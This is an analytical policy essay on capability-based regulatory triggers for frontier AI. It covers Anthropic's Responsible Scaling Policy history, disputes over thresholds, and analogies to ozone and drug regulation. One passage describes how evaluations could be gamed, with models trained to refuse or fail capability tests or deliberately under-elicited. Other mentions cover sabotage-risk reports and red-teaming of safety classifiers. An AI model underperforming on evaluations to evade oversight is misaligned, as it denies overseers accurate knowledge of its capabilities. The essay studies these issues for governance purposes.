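Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, makes the best case that early alarms weaken later ones. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) accepts that the risks are real but objects to early alarms on political grounds. To win restrictive rules against a danger that has not yet appeared, advocates have to describe it vividly. They usually hedge, but the hedges get lost in short meetings and press coverage, and politicians remember the dire scenario. When that scenario doesn't happen on time, politicians believe the next warning less, even if the evidence for it is better.

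Leicht's example is biological weapons. Advocates cited the risk of AI-assisted pathogens to make the danger concrete, and some decision-makers came to see the threat as more urgent than the evidence justified. When later research suggested that current models posed limited biological risk, the advocates who had relied on the example lost credibility.

Casado's essay describes two warnings that evidently made the next one easier to dismiss. He recalls that many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, although far more powerful models have since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. He also recalls predictions that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, and says he has not seen a single meaningful example. Neither case is evidence about what a model could do in 2026.

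Leicht also argued that rules against future dangers unite opponents, because they impose paperwork and reporting at once while their benefits are distant and mostly invisible. Those opponents then stay organised. He expected the critics of SB 1047 to return for the next safety bill, already knowing each other and which attacks worked. He would have spent the early years building government testing institutes, which attract far less opposition and gain the credibility to recommend rules later.

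The record since 2024 is mixed. California enacted SB 53 a year after the veto, and New York and Illinois followed, so the fight over SB 1047 did not prevent later legislation. But SB 53 is mainly about transparency, and the stricter state bills failed, roughly as Leicht would have predicted. The American institute he praised also survived a change of government and is now called CAISI.

Later evidence gives less support to his biological example. By July 2025, according to the Science paper, Anthropic and OpenAI had raised their assessments of the biological weapons risk from their newest models. The early warnings look a couple of years premature rather than wrong, though a politician who heard them may not care about the difference.

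Passing a trigger also requires less alarm than Leicht assumes. Supporters of an outright restriction have to persuade legislators that the danger is near. A trigger's burdensome requirements don't apply until a model reaches the threshold, so its supporters only have to persuade legislators that the danger is possible. Transformer makes this point in its defence of if-then commitments. If dangerous capabilities never appear, the trigger never fires, and companies only have to write a plan and test their models regularly. This argument works only if the test is reasonably good, because a trigger that fires on a harmless model is an official, public false alarm.

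Leicht acknowledges that the main limit of his argument is its assumption that risks grow fairly smoothly, with some smaller harms that would show the need for regulation before the large ones occur. If dangerous abilities appear suddenly, there may be no such warning, and credibility saved for later would be of little use.

### Distortion

Economists call the distortion problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the case of AI, the argument is that developers will respond to a trigger by changing the measured result without reducing the danger.

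Developers could avoid a trigger in several ways. If the trigger depends on training compute, a developer can train a smaller, specialised model, the kind Newsom worried about. If it depends on a quiz, the developer can train the model to refuse or fail the questions. It can also put little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities, which is hard for an outsider to detect. A cap on pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text, would raise the same problem.

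Harsh penalties may discourage testing altogether. Reason notes that the criminal penalties in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law usually means ignoring a known risk. A company that tests for a precursor trait and gets an ambiguous result then knows about the risk, while a company that never tested can more plausibly claim that it did not. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would itself monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their life, which would partly offset the incentive to avoid testing.

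Some apparent distortion is what the rule is meant to produce. If a developer actually removes a model's knowledge of pathogens to stay below a biological threshold, the trigger has served its purpose even though it never took effect. The harm comes when the score falls but the ability remains. Evaluators can make such cases rarer by keeping the questions secret, training the model on the dangerous task to see whether the ability comes back, and having someone other than the developer run the tests.

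Even without a legal trigger, competition gives companies a reason to test quickly and find little. Soon after the SB 1047 veto, Transformer pointed to reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing. A trigger adds to that pressure, but it can also give someone outside the company the power to check its tests.

### Requiring triggers without fixing their content

Transformer argued that the law should hold companies to their own if-then commitments without yet specifying what those commitments must contain, because nobody knew enough about which capabilities to look for, how to test for them, or how to make them safe. Government could offer guidance on these questions in the meantime.

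This avoids much of what advocates of delay fear. If one company chooses a bad test, the error affects only that company's models, and other companies may choose better tests. Hardening is also a smaller problem, since a company can replace its own thresholds, as SB 53 allows. Legislators don't have to predict which danger will come first, so they risk less credibility.

A mandatory framework whose content the company writes does least to address distortion. The company can legally choose an indicator and threshold that its next model will not reach, and still pass an audit. Competing companies may also end up with whichever threshold is cheapest. Casar's complaint about voluntary commitments, that no other industry works according to its own risk tolerance, applies nearly as well to such a framework.

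According to Transformer, SB 1047 was itself a law of this kind, but Newsom vetoed it. His letter objected to the test for which models the bill covered, not to this aspect of it, and asked for rules based on empirical evidence. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and accepted that the state might have to act alone. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still uses training compute to help decide which developers it covers. It differs mainly in the duties it places on them, so he evidently found the poor proxy tolerable once those duties were lighter.

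### Which objections are about timing

An objection to a binding trigger is about timing if it would not apply to the same rule adopted a few years later, with the same penalties and amendment procedure but a validated test.

The argument about lost credibility passes this check most clearly. People believe a warning more readily when they can see the danger and the test has a track record. But the argument is against alarming forecasts and heavy restrictions, and Leicht himself wanted governments to build testing institutes immediately.

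Waiting could fix only some of a trigger's errors. Better laboratory trials would make weapons tests more accurate, so a later trigger would catch fewer harmless models and miss fewer dangerous ones, provided that somebody does the research while legislators wait. But Newsom's objection to using cost and computation would still apply in 2030, because they indicate a model's size rather than its danger. Fixing that requires a different indicator. Someone has to define the precursor traits and choose tests for them, and legislators could start on that now.

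Hardening concerns how a rule changes after adoption, and a validated threshold can also go out of date. Officials may defend it for longer because it once had good evidence behind it. Delay would help if AI progress were about to slow down, since a threshold chosen afterwards would last longer, but METR's latest results show no sign of a slowdown.

The risk that developers will game a test may count against waiting until it is validated. Researchers who validate a test while nothing depends on it measure its error rates when developers have no reason to game it. Those rates may not hold once a release depends on the result.

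Several objections to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act are only about the severity of the action. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral. The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026) objects that banning advances in AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. Even a perfect capability test would not resolve either objection. It might make the ban worse in ITIF's view, since accurately banning the most capable systems would stop the ones from which ITIF expects the most benefit.

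The objections that concern timing apply to the part of a rule that depends on the doubtful test. They are reasons to postpone a ban or release limit tied to a score on a weapons test, but not a duty to run that test, let outsiders repeat it and publish the method.

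## The case for adopting early and the record of company triggers

If developers had to run a test and publish the method, others could see how good the test is, but developers could still ignore the result. Holden Karnofsky wanted developers to act on imperfect tests because he thought tests and safeguards both improve with use. Anthropic did roughly that from September 2023 until February 2026, when it withdrew the most demanding part of its promise. Supporters and critics of if-then commitments now draw opposite lessons from that period.

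### Karnofsky's argument

In his December 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky begins by comparing AI with older industries. Nuclear regulators put probabilities on a limited set of events that could damage a reactor core. The US Food and Drug Administration generally asks for studies of a drug's effects on indicators chosen in advance. AI has no such short list. To manage the weapons risk alone, a developer would want to know which steps of production a model can help with, for which weapons and which people, and what would stop those people from stealing the model. Other industries took decades to reach working agreement on questions like these, and Karnofsky thinks AI could take as long.

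Research is especially slow here because the worry is about models that don't exist yet, so there are no incidents to study or count. Good answers may not come until clearly dangerous models exist, and by then the risk may already be large. Karnofsky uses this point against both people who would halt AI until risk management matures and people who would leave AI unregulated until then. Either policy sounds reasonable if that takes two years, but much less so if it takes thirty.

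He takes his alternative from the software business. AI companies release a product before they fully understand it, see what goes wrong and fix it. An early if-then commitment would likewise be a rough first version that a company tries out and improves. In 2024 the realistic alternative to a rough commitment was usually no commitment. He argues that critics should worry less about whether each threshold has a rigorous basis and more about how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the open questions it has listed.

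The comparison with products is weak in one respect. Customers complain quickly when a product fails, and a false trigger also produces complaints, because the company loses money by holding back a harmless model. But a missed trigger may go unnoticed until somebody uses the model to do harm. A company that learns only from experience will therefore hear far more about rules that are too strict than about rules that are too loose.

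Karnofsky himself limits the argument when he turns to governments. A company can revise its policy as often as it likes, but every change to a statute means another political fight, perhaps with a different balance of power. Handing the job to an agency is also hard to reverse. He therefore suggests laws that require companies to write risk policies but let them decide the details, government institutes that advise but have little enforcement power, and general guidance for courts. His essay supports early commitments and early institutions much more than an early statutory threshold.

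He also has a personal stake. The essay discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the new version of its policy. His account of that policy is the most detailed from inside the company, but it defends a change that he pushed for and that freed the company from a potentially very expensive obligation.

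### How use might improve a test

The essay says little about how experience would make a test better. Most obviously, a commitment forces the developer to run the test on each important model, including models it would rather release at once, and errors come to light if somebody publishes them. The developer also has a reason to spend money on improving a test that can delay a release, since a better one might clear the model. And when a result has consequences, people start to argue about what the rule means, so wording that was harmless in a statement of principles becomes a practical problem.

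Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind, is the best place to check whether any of this happens. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline, ASL-3 was stricter, and Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more. If a model needed safeguards that the company could not yet provide, the company would pause. The version history that Anthropic (2026) publishes shows how often the rules changed:

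| Version | In force from | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Tests every three months, including a test of autonomy on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours; a sixfold safety buffer |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months; more flexible rules |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes; two AI research thresholds in place of one |
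| 2.2 | May 2025 | A narrower ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No pause commitment; one AI research threshold; public risk reports and safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power over external review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
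| 3.4 | July 2026 | The current version on 2 December 2026, according to Anthropic (2026) |

Regular testing did expose errors. In its review of the first year, Anthropic reported that its latest tests had finished three days late, a negligible delay. It also reported that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. This was more serious, because weak elicitation causes missed triggers. In one area, the tests had not been designed to provide the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic said its techniques could not predict capabilities that far ahead with any confidence.

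After a year of using the original policy, the company began to track gaps in elicitation, which improved the indicator. It dealt with the late tests by loosening the rule, doubling the interval between tests on the grounds that rushed testing is worse testing. It didn't solve the buffer problem, but acknowledged in the new policy that the original rule had required something nobody could measure.

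A duty can also prompt work before it takes effect. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assessed whether the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and found the risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic described the exercise as practice for obligations that the policy might later impose, and METR reviewed it.

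### May 2025: a trigger fires on doubt

Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under ASL-2 only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The company had to show that a model fell short, so doubt about its capabilities meant stricter safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give a dangerous level of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI, Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

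When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described the evidence on biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before such long studies finish. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months after the activation, and despite a well-funded randomised controlled trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

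Anthropic paid for a controlled trial while a rule was in force, as advocates of early triggers would predict, and such a trial is close to what advocates of validated measures ask for. But it didn't settle the matter, which is awkward for both sides of the argument about waiting. A legislature that had postponed its trigger until the results came out would have waited most of a year and then faced the same question about a newer model.

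Karnofsky concludes that he was wrong to imagine a single risk line, which a company would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, yet late enough that the evidence would persuade governments to act. In practice, a company loses the ability to show that a model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous. A trigger can fire at either point. Anthropic's fired at the earlier one, and nobody can yet say whether it was a false trigger.

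The activation improved the safeguards much more than the tests. Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and made them hard to get around. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. He also credits it with securing cooperation from the many teams that had to install them, keep their running costs down, handle complaints about blocked requests and decide who deserved an exemption. He doubts that Anthropic would have made the classifiers as robust without this policy or one very like it, though he is unsure that the result was worth all the effort.

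Writing a public report on the safeguards also helped. Karnofsky, who worked on it, found that it showed staff where the weakest points were. Later, when someone proposed loosening a classifier, colleagues would point out that the next update would have to explain why. Even so, the company missed a serious fault. A commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap it had not noticed earlier, and adopted a less favourable assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A trigger that fires on time may therefore give no protection if the action it requires fails unnoticed.

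The security half of ASL-3 went less well. Staff disagreed about whether the goal included stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the model's weights. In the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available, and he may be right. But Anthropic settled the dispute by choosing the easier reading of a rule it had to follow itself, although in theory the dispute should have produced a better rule.

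### What version 3.0 gave up

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) implied that the company would stop developing and deploying models if it could not keep their risks acceptable, but version 3.0 removed that implication. Williams and Freund list the other losses in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's commitment to security strong enough to resist theft by states became a recommendation for the whole industry. The company also dropped a promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

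Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections. It added regular risk reports that also cover some models it uses only internally, and a public roadmap of safety goals that it grades itself on. The goals don't bind the company, but they can still lead it to do safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated way to attack its own biological-weapons classifiers, aiming to match everyone in its bug bounty programme combined, and completed that goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

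Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it could not meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that found the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Only the first reason is about measurement, and a better test would probably not have preserved the commitment to pause. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build security that could withstand state attackers in that time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost to a stop. A perfect indicator would only have told Anthropic when it was required to make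 a pause it didn't want. Ambiguous test results still made things worse, because a company that stops without convincing evidence of danger may persuade nobody. Karnofsky feared that people would see it as crying wolf.

OpenAI adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic's first version, and it also combined a firm rule with soft measures. OpenAI barred the deployment of models above "medium" risk, but described the levels that this rule depended on as "speculative". Karnofsky quotes that admission as a healthy sign of a first draft. But it is risky to attach a strict consequence to a threshold that the company itself doesn't trust, because unless the threshold becomes clearer before a model reaches it, the company has to decide under pressure what it meant.

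### A threshold of two, and a reading of 1.97

The thresholds for automated AI research show the problem most clearly. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully do an entry-level researcher's job, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped the entry-level threshold and kept only a higher one, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic had by then begun to publish a sabotage report for each clearly stronger model, whether or not it crossed the threshold.

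Readers soon found the new threshold unclear because it could have referred to researchers' productivity or to the pace at which models improve, and those can differ a lot. Version 3.1 settled on the pace of improvement five weeks later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a worked example. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Progress is compared with both the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research and the pace Anthropic would now expect without AI's help. It must also be plausible that automation, not extra staff or compute, accounts for much of the doubling.

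This improvement in the definition came from argument over the wording. The blogger thezvi also noticed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the threshold definitions had become more specific by August. But nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so even a precise threshold rests on an estimate. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, METR had already concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

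In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up the company's progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

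The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, far smaller than any believable error in such an estimate, so informed people disagreed. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra judged that the company had crossed it, giving a personal view without access to the unredacted evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

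Anthropic's position changed within weeks. Zinner compares three versions of its securities filing. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. In the 10 November version, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. These judgments are consistent because the policy lets the company count expected as well as observed progress. That is sensible when the evidence arrives late, but it means outsiders have to check a forecast.

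Outsiders can't check a voluntary policy well, because they see errors only as far as the company allows. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave evaluators extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. After almost three years of operating its policy, Anthropic still concedes in version 3.4 that it cannot specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

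### The reason not to declare a threshold crossed

Karnofsky also says that under Anthropic's old policy, staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund describe the same incentive and add that it could give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

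This kind of pressure does the most harm when the evidence is ambiguous. If the threshold is two, no company could plausibly deny that a result of ten crosses it. But if the result is 1.97, someone has to decide how to treat the uncertainty, and a person who expects a pause to follow will find reasons to hesitate before declaring the threshold crossed. Better measurement would leave less room for such choices, and people would have less motive to avoid declaring a crossing if the consequences were milder.

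The record fits this account fairly well. The ASL-3 requirements were manageable, and Anthropic activated them while still unsure they were needed. The next AI research threshold carried heavier duties, and Anthropic concluded, on grounds it called subjective, that its models had not reached it. After version 3.0 of its policy removed the threat of a pause, the company declared that higher threshold met before it could see the evidence in a current model.

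Other explanations are possible. The November declaration may be correct, since models improved a great deal during 2026. A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to disclose risks it might otherwise play down. The August report was not fully candid even though the penalty was light, since METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Competition and reputation give a company reasons to choose its words carefully even if its policy would not make it stop.

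### Two readings of the record

Some critics object mainly to a broken promise. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a clause in version 2 that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent ones. But employees had described the policy in much stronger terms. One of them, Evan Hubinger, publicly insisted that the conditions for a pause were very clear. As thezvi reads version 3.0, Anthropic is willing to cross a threshold first, and outsiders can only decide how far to trust its leaders. Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first, but they came to think that admitting the constraint was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow in practice.

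Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of AI companies within the AI safety community, argues that if-then commitments failed because evaluators never produced clear enough tests for the "if", and companies and governments never truly accepted the "then". He recalls that about three years earlier, much of the AI safety community chose to build evaluations and conditional policies instead of asking governments to slow AI directly, which he thinks was a serious mistake. He would have preferred rules that take effect at once, such as liability for harm, limits on computing power or a moratorium on new data centres. He says he has never seen a workable proposal for connecting a capability test to a government's decisions.

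Karnofsky replied that political will for slowing AI had fallen short of what he hoped, but that this counted even more heavily against people who wanted to slow AI immediately. He had seen almost no support for capping training runs, and more for rules based on evaluations. He also disputed the history, arguing that interest in evaluations came before if-then commitments and that evaluations are useful without them. Habryka answered that he had never relied on a sudden pause in 2023, and pointed to SB 1047's liability provisions and proposals for data-centre moratoriums as signs of support for direct rules.

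METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also disputed part of Habryka's account. She said METR's purpose was to find out how dangerous current and near-future systems are and explain this to the world, so that people can make better-informed decisions if political will grows. She thought this purpose had stayed broadly the same, though she might have emphasized conditional commitments more in the past. She also thought Habryka overstated how much experienced technical talent METR had drawn from other safety work. She defended the value of measurement but did not show that companies will obey a trigger.

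Habryka is right that the most demanding commitment disappeared before it stopped a model, and that using the tests did not make them decisive. But he goes too far in treating the whole approach as empty. In May 2025, a stated condition led a company to install safeguards it probably would not have built otherwise, and California, New York and Europe have since put the practice of writing such policies into law.

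Habryka's claim that direct rules would have done better is harder to assess. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Congress is unlikely to pass the Sanders ban, but Habryka can reply that such proposals might have fared better if more people had worked on them from the start. One company's experience with its own policy cannot show what a different political campaign would have achieved. It does support him on a narrower point, that liability and construction limits don't depend on anyone deciding whether a factor is 1.97 or 2.

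### From voluntary to binding triggers

A regulator enforcing a statute would face almost the same ambiguity. It would have been no more able than Anthropic to show from the 2025 biology results that the risk was low or high, and it would also face trials that finish after the next model is out. A law that required proof of danger before imposing any obligations would probably not have been triggered at any point while ASL-3 was in force.

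Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause applies much less to a binding trigger. The company feared that careful developers would stop while careless ones continued. A binding trigger would also cover its domestic rivals, so none of them could gain by ignoring it. Foreign developers might remain outside, and an American law would not by itself make security against state attackers achievable. Legislatures could still learn from which of the company's requirements worked. Karnofsky found that the goal of resisting misuse was ambitious but achievable, while the higher goals were so far out of reach that staff lost the urgency they had felt while working toward ASL-3.

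A law could strengthen a company's incentive to deny that its model has crossed a threshold, because the company would face a fine or a ban on release as well as embarrassment. It might also make companies less candid. Anthropic published its missed deadline and weak elicitation when no regulator could punish it for them. If it had faced legal penalties, its lawyers might have advised it to disclose less. But a law, unlike a voluntary policy, can require that the measuring be done by someone with no stake in the result, and that companies disclose evidence they would rather redact.

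A company's clearest advantage over a legislature is that it can revise its rules quickly. Anthropic repaired the wording of its AI research threshold in five weeks, and few legislatures could do that in a year. But it used the same freedom to remove the pause. It also added thresholds and strengthened external review. Still, a company that can rewrite its own rules will tend to remove the parts that constrain it most, which are the parts that would matter if a model turned out to be dangerous.

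A company can also hold back without a trigger. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its policy allowed the pause but did not require it, and the company can end it at any time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he now wants legislation that includes audits, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's. Those evaluators would not lose money by declaring a threshold crossed. Others' ability to check their verdict would depend on who controlled the redactions.

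## Whether early rules improved their measures in drug approval and ozone protection

Anthropic could reword a threshold in five weeks because nobody else had to agree. Governments have also adopted rules that rely on measures they knew to be rough, and two of those rules are more than thirty years old. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved some drugs on early signs that they work. The history of both rules is evidence about two claims in the case for early triggers: that using a rule improves its indicator, and that governments revise the rules they adopt early.

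### Binding limits on estimated values

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, differ in how much ozone they destroy. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) accounts for this with ozone-depleting potentials. A chemical's potential is the amount of ozone that a given mass of it destroys, divided by the amount that the same mass of CFC-11 destroys, so CFC-11 has a potential of 1.0. The protocol lists CFC-115 at 0.6 and halon-1301, which is used in fire extinguishers, at 10.0.

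Each country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by the chemical's potential and adds up the results within a group of similar chemicals:

calculated level = Σ (tonnes × ozone-depleting potential)

A country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 1,000 tonnes of CFC-115 would have a calculated level of 1,600. The treaty caps this total at a percentage of the country's own level in a base year, 1986 for the main CFCs. A wrong ozone-depleting potential could therefore lead a country to cut the less harmful chemical first.

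According to a note under the table, the potentials "are estimates based on existing knowledge" and will be reviewed periodically. For some chemicals that the treaty's members added later, the table gives only a range, and countries must use the highest value. The range for HCFC-235 is 0.03 to 0.52, so countries must use 0.52, about 17 times the lowest value. Part of that range reflects real differences between forms of the molecule, but the rule still prevents countries from using the uncertainty to justify a lower value.

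### How the limits changed

At least every four years, panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. The member countries can then adjust the potentials or the limits. The secretariat circulates any proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The change takes effect six months after official notice and binds every member, including those that voted against it. A country that cannot accept the change can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

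The table shows how far the members tightened the limit on the main CFCs. The first row comes from the original *Montreal Protocol*, and the second from the London adjustments, which the Marine Mammal Commission has reprinted.

| Decision | Limit on a developed country's use of the main CFCs, relative to 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | A freeze, then 80 percent from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998 |
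| London, 1990 | 50 percent from 1995, 15 percent from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25 percent from 1994, zero from 1996 |

Within five years, a plan to halve CFCs by the late 1990s had become a plan to end them by 1996, except for uses the members agreed were essential. Developing countries had until 2010.

Small corrections were just as easy. Many companies were using HCFCs in place of CFCs, and in December 1995 the members lowered a figure in the HCFC cap from 3.1 to 2.8 percent. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows that the change replaced three words with three others. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the new figure bound all members from 5 August 1996, eight months after the vote.

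The quick procedure can change numbers only for chemicals already on the treaty's lists. To control a new chemical, the members must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the governments that ratify it.

The treaty is strong evidence that governments can revise an early rule, since its members had adjusted it seven times by 2018. It helped that scientists tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs in these years and that manufacturers developed substitutes, and governments might have tightened the limits under any treaty. But without the adjustment procedure, each tightening would have needed another round of ratification, and any government could have stayed out.

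The evidence that the rule improved its indicator is much weaker. The adjustments from 1990 to 2007 changed how much countries could produce and consume, but the ozone-depletion potentials of the main CFCs are still the 1987 figures, despite the note saying they would be revised. The members used the assessments to decide how fast to lower the limits, and had little reason to correct the potentials, because once the limit is zero, a country may not use a CFC whatever its potential. An AI trigger can't avoid its measurement problem this way unless legislators want to ban the models altogether.

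### Drugs approved on a surrogate

The FDA normally wants evidence that a drug helps patients live longer or feel better. Gathering that evidence can take years, which patients with a serious disease and no adequate treatment may not have. Under accelerated approval, the agency may rely on a surrogate endpoint, an earlier and easier measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict the real benefit. In cancer, the usual surrogates are whether tumours shrink and how long patients go before the disease gets worse. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check the benefit, usually while it sells the drug. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

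Drug trials use surrogates to predict whether patients will live longer, roughly as AI tests use biology quizzes to estimate the risk of a weapons attack. Unlike the builders of AI tests, the FDA can require a trial that measures survival directly.

Many of these trials ran late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted by the end of 2021 still had unfinished trials. Thirty-five of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials between five and almost twelve years late. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with late trials. The FDA or the companies had withdrawn 13 percent of all the accelerated approvals,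 half of them since January 2021.

How the drugs fared was the subject of Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*. They used public FDA data to find every cancer drug that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023, counting each use of a drug separately. For the 46 uses approved by 2017, which had more than five years of follow-up, they checked whether a confirmatory trial had shown longer survival or better quality of life:

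| Outcome among the 46 | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial showed longer survival or better quality of life | 20 (43 percent) |
| FDA converted the approval to a regular one | 29 (63 percent) |
| Approval withdrawn | 10 (22 percent) |
| Still unresolved, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 (15 percent) |

The FDA therefore made at least nine approvals permanent without a trial that showed either benefit. The nine drugs may still be useful. Oncology Nursing News' *Less Than Half of Recently Approved Cancer Drugs Show a Clinical Benefit* notes that larger or longer trials might have found a benefit, though the method could also have overstated the number of successes.

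Liu and colleagues found that the average wait for withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the decade, while conversion to regular approval slowed from 1.6 years to 3.6.

### Why the surrogates did not improve much

In theory, accelerated approval can test its own surrogate measures, because each confirmatory trial can provide evidence of whether a surrogate works. If enough trials measure both tumour shrinkage and survival, for example, researchers can see how well the first predicts the second, and the FDA can stop accepting surrogates that predict badly.

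But many confirmatory trials measured another surrogate. Liu and colleagues looked at the 48 approvals that the FDA converted across the whole period. The agency based 19 conversions on survival and 28 on surrogates, mostly the time before the disease got worse, and granted the remaining one despite a negative trial. A trial that checks one surrogate against another cannot show whether either predicts survival.

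After three decades, the link between the common cancer surrogates and patient outcomes is still poor. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, describe the surrogates' association with survival or quality of life as weak to moderate. Knowing this is an achievement, and some of the knowledge comes from confirmatory trials. Yet the FDA still accepts the same surrogates, so learning more about them has not led to better ones.

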